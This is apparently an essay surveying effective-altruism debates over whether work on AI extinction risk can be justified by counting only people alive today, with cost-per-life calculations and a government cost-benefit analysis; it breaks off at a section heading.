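Alexander also argued that longtermists would rarely act differently from thoughtful people who care only about the next century. Longtermists might put more money into slowly improving society's values, or into raising economic growth by a tiny amount that compounds over centuries. He observed that few did, because most expected AI to end or transform civilisation within a hundred years.

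To find a case where the two would clearly disagree, he had to construct one. One option is certain to save a billion people from poverty. The other has a 1 per cent chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the sums are:

- for ending poverty, 1 billion × 0.1 = the equivalent of 100 million lives;
- for preventing the war, 10 billion × 0.01 = 100 million lives.

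Someone who counts only the people in the example should be indifferent, but a longtermist would strongly prefer to prevent the war, because the war would also keep every later generation from being born.

Alexander thought this choice would almost never come up, because nobody can save a billion people from poverty with certainty. He had included the certainty only to make the numbers match. He calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, which the charities recommended by GiveWell, an organisation that assesses cost-effectiveness, could save for $30 million. But he believed that anyone with $30 million to spend on existential risk could probably achieve a much better chance than that.

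However, the example also works on a smaller scale. On Alexander's assumptions, saving a million people from poverty is worth as much as cutting the probability of the war by a thousandth of a percentage point, and a large donor could face a choice of about that size. One commenter noted that GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, can help a limited number of them with fairly high confidence. Alexander's conclusion therefore depends on existential risk being cheap to reduce, which he asserted without much evidence.

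Commenters also found practical differences he had not mentioned. A bunker that shelters a few thousand people barely changes the death toll of a pandemic, but it could save the human species, so it matters far more to a longtermist. Longtermists also need the risk to fall permanently, as Thorstad's model shows, while people concerned with their own lifetimes need it to stay low only that long. The commenter who raised the bunker example acknowledged that it matters less for AI, but the longtermist need for a permanent fall in risk applies to AI too.

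The most serious objection came from a commenter who had worked on the problem for years. Longtermism can justify the work even if the chance of catastrophe is very low, but the warning that "you and everyone you know" will die sounds urgent only if the chance is at least about 1 per cent. The commenter considered the published arguments for such high numbers brittle. He based his own estimate on a feeling built up over years, which he could offer others only as testimony, so a newcomer who hears the short pitch has to take the probability largely on trust.

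Somebody who taught introductory EA courses suggested making such numbers concrete by converting them into expected deaths per year. A 10 per cent chance of extinction over a century means about 7 million expected deaths a year, roughly 17 times as many as malaria causes. A 1 per cent chance means 700,000 a year, still comparable with malaria, and a 0.1 per cent chance means 70,000. The teacher thought the last figure too low to justify as many resources as more likely dangers.

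### The chance of dying young

In July, a 23-year-old man in Britain who worked on AI safety, writing under a pseudonym, calculated his own risk from AI. He said it annoyed him when people called AI safety a longtermist cause, because the label made it sound abstract and remote. He wanted to show that the danger to people alive today followed from estimates that EA already accepted.

He took Cotra's probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as humans across most tasks, would arrive in each year. He multiplied each year's probability by a 7.9 per cent chance that AGI leads to an existential catastrophe, a figure he drew from a report by Joe Carlsmith. For other causes of death, he used British actuarial tables. He estimated a 3.7 per cent chance that AI would kill him in the thirty years to 2052 and a 5.3 per cent chance that he would die of something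 else in that time.

His headline figure of 41 per cent was the chance that AI would be the cause of his death *if* he died within thirty years. It is his 3.7 per cent chance of dying from AI in that period divided by his 9 per cent chance of dying from any cause. He had about a 91 per cent chance of living longer than that. AI came out as his most likely single cause of early death because no other cause accounts for more than about 1.3 per cent, a quarter of the remaining 5.3 per cent.

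The 41 per cent is high partly because so few people die between 23 and 53. Over a longer period the chance of dying of natural causes approaches 100 per cent, while in his model the chance of dying from AI can never exceed 7.9 per cent. One critic compared AI to buses, arguing that buses kill more young people than Alzheimer's disease does, but that this is no reason to worry more about buses. The author answered that dying young means losing many more years of life. That is a fair reply, but it is a reason to use the 3.7 per cent and count the years lost, which are not included in the 41 per cent.

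The inputs could also have been too high or too low. Carlsmith's figure overstated the risk of death because it covered any permanent loss of human control, including cases in which people survive. But Carlsmith had more than doubled his estimate since writing the report. The author warned that almost nobody outside EA had studied these questions seriously, so his sources were probably biased towards high estimates.

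The author had also left out other catastrophes. One reader assumed a 0.39 per cent annual chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia, and a 50 per cent chance that any given person in Britain would die in it. Over thirty years, that gives each person about a 5.7 per cent chance of dying in a nuclear exchange, which is higher than the risk from AI and slightly higher than the risk from all natural causes. On those numbers, AI's share of early deaths falls to about a quarter. The reader acknowledged that some estimates of nuclear risk were much lower, but the author still accepted the criticism and added a note that his post was not an argument for putting AI ahead of other global catastrophic risks.

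He did not claim that self-interest was a sufficient reason to work on AI safety, because one person can change the overall risk only very slightly. He also did not think that concern for living people alone clearly made AI the top priority. He expected that valuing the long-term future at two to ten times as much as the present would be enough, rather than 10³⁰ times. The rest of the debate mostly ignored this moderate position, which probably describes many people who care about their grandchildren but would not accept Bostrom's calculations.

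Several readers also disliked the post because of how dwelling on death might affect people. One was more worried about young members of EA dying by suicide or through risky behaviour in the next decade than about their dying in an existential catastrophe, and suspected that fixating on extinction was linked to poor mental health. The author said this had been his biggest hesitation about publishing. Another reader feared that people who dwell on their own deaths think less imaginatively and make worse career decisions.

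### Yglesias's malaria parasite

In August the journalist Matt Yglesias brought the argument to a wider audience with *What's long-term about “longtermism”?*, a column in his newsletter, Slow Boring. After reading MacAskill's book, he concluded that self-described longtermists who worked on AI had no especially unusual ideas about the long term. They claimed that AI research had a significant chance of causing human extinction within 20 to 40 years. He considered that claim very controversial, but saw nothing controversial in adding that someone should try to prevent the extinction.

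He asked readers to imagine that people running a bednet programme discovered a new malaria parasite that was very likely to wipe out humanity within the lifetime of people now living. They would need to persuade the public that the parasite was real, but they wouldn't need to explain the philosophy of giving that had led them to distribute bednets.

Yglesias thought the confusion came from the movement's history. In his view, EA's original challenge was about values, since nobody disputes that Burundi is poorer than Baltimore, and people who give to aquariums already know that public health saves more lives. The disagreement over AI risk is instead about facts, because everyone would care about the risk if they believed in it. In *More Longtermism*, Ball (2022), who had just written a post against longtermism, found the column "pretty compelling" but still rejected many of its premises.

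The parasite example is persuasive partly because the parasite is "very likely" to kill everyone. If the chance were 1 per cent, people would still want something done, but they would also ask how much money to take from existing malaria programmes. The forecaster Eli Lifland had concluded that existential risk would no longer come first for somebody who ignored future people. Yglesias replied that the whole idea of prioritising was "a little bit fake". He wrote five columns a week and could not usefully devote them all to AI, while giving a tenth of his subscription revenue to GiveWell's fund took little of his time. He had never met anyone who claimed to need another $75 million for a plan with a high probability of preventing extinction, and thought that such a person would easily find the money.

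This is a reasonable answer for a columnist, who can support several causes at once and soon runs out of useful things to say about any one of them. It works less well for a foundation with a fixed budget or a student choosing a career. They have to give up some causes to pursue others, and their choice may depend on how much weight they give to future people.

### MacAskill's reply

MacAskill replied in the comments on Alexander's post in August. He said the question kept him up at night, and he opposed choosing one message for everybody. He argued that listeners to two similar podcasts can respond to very different ideas, that "future generations" gets a different reaction from "the unborn", and that people who have spent years thinking about a subject find it hard to imagine hearing about it for the first time. He cited a test by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, as evidence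 that messages about longtermism did about as well with the educated public as messages about existential risk, and proposed promoting both to see which caught on.

His deeper objection was that Alexander wanted to promote a means instead of a goal. He argued that people who have adopted only your means won't change course with you when circumstances change or you learn something new, as people who share your goal would. For example, if campaigners tell people to eat less meat for their health, people may switch from beef to chicken, which is bad for animals because it takes many more chickens to provide the same amount of meat. Similarly, he said, environmentalists who opposed nuclear power in the 1970s created a lasting hostility to one of the best sources of clean energy.

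MacAskill doubted that longtermists and other people agreed about what to do. He thought any such agreement was "very fragile", since it could break down as more money reached the field or as the evidence changed. He thought a sane world would do far more about global catastrophic risk even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years, but he did not want to rely much on the two camps continuing to agree.

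He described three ways in which leading with extinction might go wrong:

- **Other ways to lose the future.** People might learn to control AI and still end up with the value lock-in described in his book. He thought a large share of the future's expected value would be lost in this way, and people recruited to prevent extinction might ignore it.
- **Accelerationism.** People who are not longtermists might learn how important AI is, notice how much it could do for them, perhaps even ending death, and decide that the risk was small by comparison. They would then try to speed AI up.
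- **Slow progress.** If AI slowed down over the following ten years, the near-term risk would look lower. Recruits who had come out of fear would leave for other things, and the people who had frightened them would lose credibility.

One reply called MacAskill's view reasonable overall and preferred promoting the milder form of longtermism to the strong one, but disagreed with him on several points. It argued that people have to believe AI is dangerous to work on AI risk, so teaching them longtermism first only adds a step. It also argued that very few people accept that AI may kill everyone and then decline to help because they care only about people alive today. If transformative AI is less than 20 years away, the reply added, a campaign to spread concern for future generations may come too late to matter.

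MacAskill's own approach relied on the kind of agreement he called fragile, since he promoted the milder form of longtermism partly because it usually leads to the same actions as the strong form. Alexander could defend leaving out longtermism altogether for the same reason. MacAskill's partial answer was that a weaker version of his beliefs was still "on track" to the full version. When the facts change, someone who cares a good deal about future generations will probably adjust in the direction MacAskill wants, while someone who fears only for their own life may not.

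### The turn to acceleration

Later events have supported the prediction about accelerationists more than the others. A critic later commented on Nanda's post with an estimate of how a pause in AI development might affect people alive today. If the risk of extinction is 2 per cent and a ten-year pause would halve it, the pause would save about 82 million expected lives. But if about 68 million people die each year and advanced AI would otherwise have saved them, the pause would lead to 680 million deaths. On these assumptions, someone who counts only people alive today should oppose the pause.

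Nanda largely conceded that long pauses look much harder to justify without longtermism. But he thought few people held a strictly person-affecting view, since most also care about their descendants and about humanity's survival. He also said that most safety work, including his own research into how AI models work internally, involves much less of a trade-off. He did not expect governments to agree to a long pause without much stronger evidence of danger, and such evidence would raise both the estimated risk and the benefit of pausing.

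In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) reaches the conclusion MacAskill had feared. He defends faster AI mainly because its effects on medicine and economic growth would benefit billions of people alive today. He would accept a one-year delay if it lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would reject a ten-year delay that lowered the risk by one point, because nearly a billion people whom AI could have saved might die in the meantime.

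Barnett's case only partly supports MacAskill's prediction, because Alexander's pitch did not make him an accelerationist. He knows the longtermist argument well and rejects it, partly because he thinks an AI civilisation that replaced humanity could still spread through space, so the future would not be empty. He also considers extinction from AI very unlikely and doubts that delay would reduce the risk. Somebody who shared his concern for living people but put the risk at 20 per cent could favour a long delay. His case does show that an argument from present lives can count against caution when the estimated risk is low enough. The disagreement can also become personal. Barnett reports in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that a prominent member of the EA community publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" for co-founding an AI startup.

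A commenter on Nanda's post had suggested, only as a plausible story, that something similar happened much earlier. In this account, the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI accepted several but not all premises of the argument about AI risk, and people who agree about the facts but have different values may accept more risk in return for power. If this account is right, the worry applies to any message that convinces people AI is important, including a longtermist one.

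Nobody has yet been able to test the prediction about slow progress, because AI has advanced quickly since 2022. The ten years MacAskill had in mind run until 2032.

### The question the short pitch leaves out

Another objection to Nanda was that EA is supposed to be an open question about how to do the most good. One commenter had moved from development aid to climate change and then to AI by continuing to ask that question, and feared that presenting EA as an answer would attract people less willing to change their minds. Nanda had anticipated this objection in his post, where he acknowledged that if early EA had been presented as a campaign against global poverty, it might never have taken up AI, and that a movement built on his pitch might miss the next important cause in the same way.

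Nanda accepted that cost for introductory material. He thought that any good campaign needs the habit of seeking the truth, but that most people working on AI could do without a readiness to switch causes. Given his estimate of the risk from AI, he doubted that anyone would find a cause more than two to five times as important. The commenter was convinced and withdrew the objection. But Nanda's answer depends heavily on his estimate. If the risk is much lower, being able to notice this and move to something else becomes more valuable, as MacAskill had argued.

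Another commenter objected that the pitch presented reducing extinction risk as the whole of EA and relegated people who work on poverty or animal welfare to a footnote. Nanda replied that most of the people writing introductions already favoured AI and biology, and that he was trying to help them do it better. After a long exchange with one critic, he said he would be happy for courses to keep some longtermism, as long as it came after the material on extinction and students knew they could work on AI without accepting it.

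### Truth, persuasion and honesty

People in the debate often switched, without noticing, between asking which argument is true, which one persuades people, and which one it is honest to lead with. Evidence on one of these questions does little to answer the others.

The arguments from present lives and from future generations can both be true. Alexander said that his advice held whether or not people in the year 30,000 matter equally, so neither attacking nor defending longtermism affected his case. The main factual disagreement is about how likely AI is to kill people soon, which affects both arguments but matters more to Alexander's. Rejecting longtermism does not raise that probability.

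Most of the evidence about what persuaded people was anecdotal, and the anecdotes conflicted. Nanda had found that many students on introductory effective altruism (EA) courses thought longtermism weird. Someone else with experience of the courses had found that students easily accepted at least the mild version of longtermism and had more trouble with the claims about AI. A person who had just finished a course reported getting stuck on the longtermism weeks and starting to doubt whether they belonged in EA. All three accounts described people who had already signed up for an EA course, so they are poor evidence about everyone else. A psychology professor suspected that many people would respond better to a hopeful picture of the future than to alarm, and warned that visions of a world run by machines would repel religious and conservative audiences. He presented this as a hunch that needed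 testing.

Even if a message is popular, the people it recruits may not stay or do useful work. MacAskill's predictions were about what supporters would do years later, and he could not have learned this from counting favourable first reactions. Claire Zabel, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, later considered how to recruit people without longtermism.

Whether the short pitch is honest depends partly on who gives it. It was honest for Nanda, who was giving newcomers his own reasons. MacAskill cared most about the long-run future, so he would have left out his main reason if he had used it. One commenter disliked MacAskill's talk of promoting "memes", which sounded as if he wanted to trick people into a belief instead of convincing them. Another thought the "most honest" approach was to be open about both the philosophical and the factual claims, and expected that anyone who accepted even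 a moderate version of either would take AI risk much more seriously. But this approach presents newcomers with two strange claims instead of one, which Nanda wanted to avoid.

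## A cost-per-life test that counts only people alive today

Nanda and Alexander believed that the lives of people alive today could justify work on AI risk, but neither had worked out what it costs to reduce the risk. In August 2022 Eli Lifland tried to estimate that cost and compared the result with other ways of saving lives. He was suspicious of their claim from the start because it seemed too convenient that someone who ignores future people would support the same cause as someone who values them as much as present ones.

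### The formula and the table

Lifland divided the money spent by the expected number of living people saved:

cost per life = money spent ÷ (present population × reduction in risk)

The reduction is in absolute terms, so lowering the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent counts as 0.001.

| Use of the money | Cost per life | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | $375 | $3 billion removes a hundredth of a 10% risk |
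| Animal welfare | $450 per human-life equivalent | ten times as effective as GiveWell's charities |
| Biological risk | $1,000 | the optimistic end of a wide range |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 | $25 billion removes a hundredth of a 40% risk of a war that kills 5 billion |
| GiveWell-style health, such as bednets | $4,500 | GiveWell's own estimate |

The AI figure comes from a rough estimate by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. Several years earlier it had suggested that another $100 million a year could reduce AI risk by 1 per cent. Lifland supposed that the spending would last 30 years, which makes $3 billion. He read the 1 per cent as a share of the existing risk, and used Ord's 10 per cent for that risk, so the money buys a tenth of a percentage point:

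$3 billion ÷ (8 billion × 0.001) = $375.

If 80,000 Hours meant a full percentage point, the cost falls to $37.50.

On Lifland's reading, reducing the risk by one percentage point costs $30 billion. If it costs ten times as much, the cost per life rises to $3,750, only a little better than bednets, and above $360 billion a point bednets are cheaper. Animal welfare work becomes more cost-effective than AI work at $36 billion a point. A lower estimate of the danger also raises the cost per life. With the 1 per cent chance of extinction that Nanda thought sufficient, Lifland's $3 billion saves lives at $3,750 each.

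The figures for biology and nuclear war are even looser. For biological risk, Lifland started from a paper that put the cost of removing a hundredth of the risk at $250 billion. With Ord's 3 per cent chance of a biological catastrophe, that comes to $104,167 per life. He then divided by about a hundred, partly because the paper described its estimate as conservative and partly because the same work would prevent lesser pandemics. He said he was assuming that nuclear risk was as hard to reduce as biological risk, but he divided the $250 billion by only ten. Dividing by a hundred, as he did for biology, would have given $125 per life and made nuclear war the cheapest item in the table.

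### Why AI's lead was not enough

In the table, saving a life through AI work costs a twelfth as much as saving one with bednets. Lifland nevertheless concluded that a strong priority for existential risk may require caring about future people. His inputs were so rough that he treated figures within a factor of ten to a hundred of each other as approximately equal, and by that standard all the options in the table are approximately equal. A longtermist could still put AI first despite much larger errors, but someone who ignores future people has no clear reason to do so, and their choice may depend on how much a hen's suffering matters.

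Someone who counts only present lives would also have less reason to single out extinction. Lifland's source expected a full-scale nuclear war to kill five billion people on average, usually without ending civilisation for good. If only present lives count, such a war is five-eighths as bad as extinction.

Moskovitz, whose money was at stake, suggested on Twitter that AI work being "merely" 4 to 20 times better than the alternative was a poor argument against the present-lives case. Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, agreed, assuming Lifland's numbers were right, but thought the available grants would reduce AI risk much less than 80,000 Hours had supposed. He suspected that the case for AI work over bednets might depend on counting future people.

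Alexander objected to using a cost-effectiveness test at all. He wrote that ordinary people choosing between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages would not consult a cost-effectiveness estimate. He added that a rigorous calculation would have to consider that human extinction would end factory farming, which might even make extinction a good thing. His own concern came from a feeling that extinction would be "extra bad", even compared with billions of deaths. Lifland answered that he was thinking mainly of people deciding whether to work on these risks. He thought it somewhat dishonest to recruit them by saying that present lives were reason enough when that was unclear, and noted that Alexander's original post had left out the feeling about extinction.

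### The price of a percentage point

The most damaging objection is that nobody knows how much it would cost to reduce the risk. One commenter said there was no evidence that $250 billion would cut biological risk by 1 per cent rather than by 0.1, 10 or 50 per cent.

A separate exchange on the Forum shows how much the result depends on this guess. A philosopher who had worked with Carl Shulman on a cost-benefit case for governments wrote that, on their more optimistic calculations, spending on existential risk saves a present life for about $9,000. The same money would save about two people from malaria. A commenter called this clearly wrong, arguing that even if it took a second Manhattan Project, at $26 billion in today's money, to reduce existential risk by 1 per cent, the cost would be $26 billion ÷ (8 billion × 0.01), or $325 per life. That is correct if the 1 per cent means a full percentage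 point, but if it means a hundredth of a 10 per cent risk, the answer is $3,250. The philosopher's and commenter's estimates differ by a factor of nearly 30. Neither had measured the cost, and the philosopher conceded that any such calculation has to be "a little vibes-based".

Lifland also gave a figure of $125 to $1,250 per life for existential risk work in general, based on a proposed fund that would pay between $100 million and $1 billion to reduce the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point. A commenter pointed out that this was the price the fund would be willing to pay, and that nobody had shown that any project could deliver at that price. NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, illustrates the difference with headphones. He values a good pair at $6,000 or more but can buy one for under $500, so he can infer little about the price from the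 value. He also lists Open Philanthropy's figure of $200 trillion for saving the world, which is likewise what success would be worth.

Even if the first percentage point of risk reduction is cheap, later ones may not be. A commenter who had written about the question for 80,000 Hours guessed that the first might cost $10 billion and save lives 20 times more cheaply than GiveWell's charities. The next might cost over $100 billion and be less than twice as cost-effective as those charities. He expected tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars to reach the field over the coming decades, so a donor who cared only about present people could easily do better by funding bednets. Lifland thought returns would probably diminish, but he also thought AI safety was so undeveloped that there might be no easy problems to solve first. He was unsure whether past work, apart from bringing people into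 the field, had done more good than harm.

### Who counts as alive today

Lifland multiplied the reduction in risk by the present population, although his risk estimates covered a century. Another commenter noted that many of those people will die of other causes in that time, and the rest will have fewer years left to lose. Suppose half of the people now alive die before a catastrophe, and each survivor loses 20 years of life to it, compared with about 40 if it happened now. The cost per present life doubles to $750, and the cost per year of life rises from about $9 to about $38. A bednet donation that gives a small child 60 more years for $4,500 costs $75 per year of life, so the advantage of AI work over bednets shrinks from eightfold to twofold. The correction is much smaller for someone who expects a catastrophe within ten or twenty years.

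Applied strictly, the same rule eliminates most of the value of animal welfare work. Farmed chickens live between 40 days and two years, and a farm that gives up cages usually does so for its next flock, so the hens alive at the time of a donation don't benefit. AI risk work would then only need to be more cost-effective than bednets.

Few people would accept the rule in ordinary life, however. In *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter*, tlevin (2022) imagines an official who writes a better kindergarten curriculum that takes six years to reach classrooms. Under the rule, this work has no value because the five-year-olds who benefit did not exist when the official did it, although a curriculum for slightly older children would count. A commenter doubted that the rule was a common alternative to longtermism. Some person-affecting views also count people who will exist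 whatever we do, so they can value the curriculum and still attach no value to the generations that extinction would prevent.

In the exchange about the Manhattan Project, another participant thought a modest discount on the future was the more plausible rival to longtermism. If births continued at the current rate of about 132 million a year, and each life counted for 1 per cent less for every year until its birth, all future births would count as 13.2 billion present lives. Adding them to the 8 billion people alive today reduces Lifland's AI figure from $375 to about $140. With a discount of 0.1 per cent a year, future births count as 132 billion lives and the figure falls to about $21. The 80,000 Hours writer guessed that existential risk becomes the top priority when future generations count for at least 10 to 100 times as much as the present one. The 0.1 per cent discount reaches that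 range, but the 1 per cent discount falls well short of it.

A researcher at Rethink Priorities tested another intermediate position in 2023 by counting everyone who will live in the next 120 to 180 years. In that model, existential risk work must remove about 0.015 percentage points of risk per billion dollars to be ten times as good as bednets. Lifland's AI figure implies about 0.033, but the more cautious scenarios fell below the threshold and came out roughly level with bednets. Using the organisation's own estimates of how much hens can suffer, campaigns against cages did better than existential risk work in every scenario the researcher considered realistic.

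### Estimates since 2022

There is still no credible estimate of what a dollar spent on AI safety achieves. Several people have produced estimates, but every estimate depends on a guess about how much the work reduces the risk.

In a model he wrote some years before publishing it in 2026, NunoSempere assumed that the AI safety community had removed between 0.01 and 2 percentage points of risk. He combined this with guesses about the community's size, pay and length of service to get a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per hundredth of a percentage point removed. For 8 billion people, that is about $2 to $1,600 per life. Even the upper figure is less than the cost of saving a life with bednets, but only because he assumed that the community had reduced the risk. SoGive, which commissioned the work, doubted several of the inputs, and NunoSempere warned that the community might have done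 net harm by drawing attention to AI.

Errors can also go unnoticed without an independent measurement to check against. NunoSempere quotes a Rethink Priorities illustration in which spending $8 billion to $20 billion reduces risk by 0.6 percentage points, and converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per hundredth of a percentage point. The correct result is $133 million to $333 million.

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures impact per career instead of per dollar. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, equivalent to 8,000 present lives. In two of the post's models, each additional worker prevents 10 or 49 microdooms, which would mean 80,000 to 392,000 lives per career. The post describes its models as "extremely naive" and assumes that AI risk exceeds 20 per cent. In the higher estimate, a workforce of ideal size reduces that risk by 20 percentage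 points, while in the lower one, expanding the field from 350 people to 10,000 reduces it by 10 points.

A commenter answered by citing Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell. Karnofsky argued in 2011 that anyone who multiplies guesses together should adjust the result heavily towards what they would expect of a typical charity, because extreme results usually come from errors. In his experience, cost-effectiveness estimates tended to prove too optimistic when investigated more closely. His argument is a good reason to distrust a figure of $2 per life more than one of $3,000, but it can't be used to work out the true cost.

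In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026), a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, valued a short career in AI safety as highly as $13.6 million in donations to GiveWell's charities. The calculation counts about 90 billion people, most of them not yet born. Counting only the 8 billion now alive reduces the figure to about $1.2 million. The calculation also assumes that each doubling of research effort removes 5 per cent of the risk, a figure from a forum comment that Hazem admitted had no empirical basis. A month later, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out that the post had misreported the group's estimate of AI catastrophe as 0.75 per cent instead of 25 per cent. By the post's own method, this error made its estimate of the career's value far too low. Hazem now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions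 imply.

The calculation also left out the possibility that safety research does harm. The researcher Michael Dickens argued in the comments that much past work had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, thought the hard part was making sure the effect was positive at all. In the Rethink Priorities model, if a project that affects the risk has a 45 per cent chance of increasing it, even a slight aversion to doing harm makes the project worse than doing nothing.

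Such numbers appear in public pitches despite these uncertainties. Effective Altruism New Zealand's *AI safety* quotes estimates from $1.06 to $1,200 per life saved, a more than thousandfold range, and compares them with GiveWell's charities.

The value governments place on preventing a death does not show that a programme is a donor's best option either. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) observed that a programme could look worthwhile when a life is valued at $10 million and still be a poor choice for a donor who can save one for $5,000. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* answers such objections by distinguishing what people would pay to avoid a death from what it costs to prevent one. It agrees that committed donors should fund whatever saves lives most cheaply.

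In September 2025, Trazzi's *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* asked whether anyone published cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety charities. Dickens replied that nobody could produce them with close to GiveWell's rigour, though he thought people should attempt rough ones more often. Zabel, who had once worked at GiveWell, added that the field changes too quickly. One study that GiveWell uses took about eight years, while a line of AI research can go out of fashion in a few. Nanda thought an estimate might be useful if it first stated the assumptions and worldview behind it. Longview said it used cost-effectiveness estimates when advising donors who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. By April 2026, the funding platform Manifund had published one analysis, which covered only people who make YouTube videos about AI safety.

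## The government cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophe

A donor who counts only present lives has to ask whether AI safety work saves them more cheaply than bednets do. Governments apply an easier test. They approve a measure if its benefits exceed its costs, and they routinely spend millions of dollars on safer roads or cleaner air to prevent one death. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that many measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would pass this test even if future generations did not matter. They mainly address longtermists, who they think should rely on this test in politics.

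### Why the longtermist argument proves too much

Many people reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Shulman and Thornley add that the premise "overshoots" if a government accepts it. On Bostrom's conservative figures, lowering the risk of extinction by a hundred-millionth would save 100 million expected lives. At $7 million a life, a low official value in the United States, that reduction would be worth $700 trillion, several times the world's annual output.

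A government that reasoned this way might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that carry a very small risk. It might build underground colonies, permanently cut off from everyone else, where residents would train to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes on consumption and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts. Its caution about new technology could also deprive living people of cures for diseases. Shulman and Thornley conclude that no democratic government could adopt such a policy and keep it, because most citizens would withdraw their support.

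One longtermist critic denied that the argument asks for too much. He said that on many moral views it would be especially bad for one generation to end humanity, and worth much extra effort to prevent. He also doubted that cost-benefit analysis would persuade anyone outside the civil service, since it bores or repels many voters. A defender answered that the analysis is a criterion for what governments should fund, and that campaigners may use other reasons to win the funding. On this view, longtermists should ask governments to fund only what the analysis justifies.

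### The value of a statistical life

The cost-benefit test requires a dollar value for reducing people's risk of death. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to reduce their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $7 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that $7 million the value of a statistical life (VSL). It measures what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk, not what any particular person's life is worth or what that person would pay to escape certain death.

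Researchers can estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay to lower their risk of death, or by observing what people spend on bicycle helmets and smoke alarms and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. US agencies rely mainly on evidence from wages. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the value at $11.8 million for 2021 and, after updates for prices and incomes, $14.2 million for 2025. Shulman and Thornley mostly use $7 million, the bottom of the department's range for 2021.

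They name *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), by the American judge Richard Posner, as a precedent for applying this method to global disasters. Parson (2007) explains in *The Big One*, a review of the book, that Posner concentrated on asteroids, abrupt climate change, bioterrorism and a particle-accelerator accident that could destroy the Earth. Posner set aside superintelligent machines because he thought they would become a real threat only after decades of scientific progress.

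Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, illustrates the method with tsunamis. Sirens and better emergency services would probably cost less than the average losses they prevent, while moving people away from the coast would mostly cost more. His figures for larger disasters are less consistent. Reason reported a talk in which he put the cost of a plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, counting $7 million for each life and $300 trillion for pain and suffering. Yet Mises Daily quotes his estimate for human extinction as $600 trillion, which is less than his figure for the plague. Parson found Posner's case for more effort on each danger persuasive, but thought he had developed his general framework thinly and applied it unevenly.

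### A package for one decade

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. The chance of escaping all three is 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83 per cent, which leaves a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe. Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85 per cent per decade. With fewer than nine billion people in the world, a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine. The average American therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years, which is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

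They then cost a package of measures for the United States:

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| The Biden administration's plan against pandemics, extended from five years to ten | $176.4 billion |
| A Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would look for new pathogens in waterways and wastewater | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Arms control and other measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
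| AI safety research and governance | up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

To be cautious, they assume a cost of $400 billion. They expect the package to lower the decade's risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, and calculate the benefit to Americans as follows:

- reduction in each American's risk of death: 0.1 × 5/9 = about 0.055 percentage points;
- expected American lives saved: 0.00055 × 330 million = 181,500;
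- value at $7 million each: $1.27 trillion;
- value after discounting at 7 per cent a year: $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion.

The last step follows the official practice of discounting benefits more the later they arrive. Shulman and Thornley use the highest standard discount rate and assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gains nothing until the end of the decade. They also calculate that about 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025. Those years alone are worth $517 billion, so the package passes the cost-benefit test even without counting people born later.

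The margin depends heavily on the size of the reduction. Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 percentage points a better estimate than 0.1. The table adds a more pessimistic case.

| Cut in the decade's risk | Value per life and discount rate | Benefit to Americans | Benefit ÷ $400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | $7 million, 7% | $65 billion | 0.16 |
| 0.1 points | $7 million, 7% | $646 billion | 1.6 |
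| 0.5 points | $7 million, 7% | $3.2 trillion | 8 |
| 0.5 points | $11.8 million, 3% | $8.05 trillion | 20 |

Valuing years of life instead of whole lives weakens the case. At $100,000 for each year of healthy life, Shulman and Thornley find that the 0.1-point cut is worth about $412 billion, barely more than it costs. At $50,000, a threshold that American health researchers often cite, the package as a whole would fail a cost-benefit test. They reply that this threshold dates from the 1990s and has no principled basis, and that many of the individual measures would still pass.

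The sum also excludes the benefits of preventing disasters that kill fewer than five billion people, and all benefits to people outside the United States. A 0.1-point cut in risk saves an expected five million people worldwide, at $80,000 each if the package costs $400 billion. That is cheap by the standards of American regulation, though a donor could save many more people for the same money with bednets.

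### What the sum does for AI

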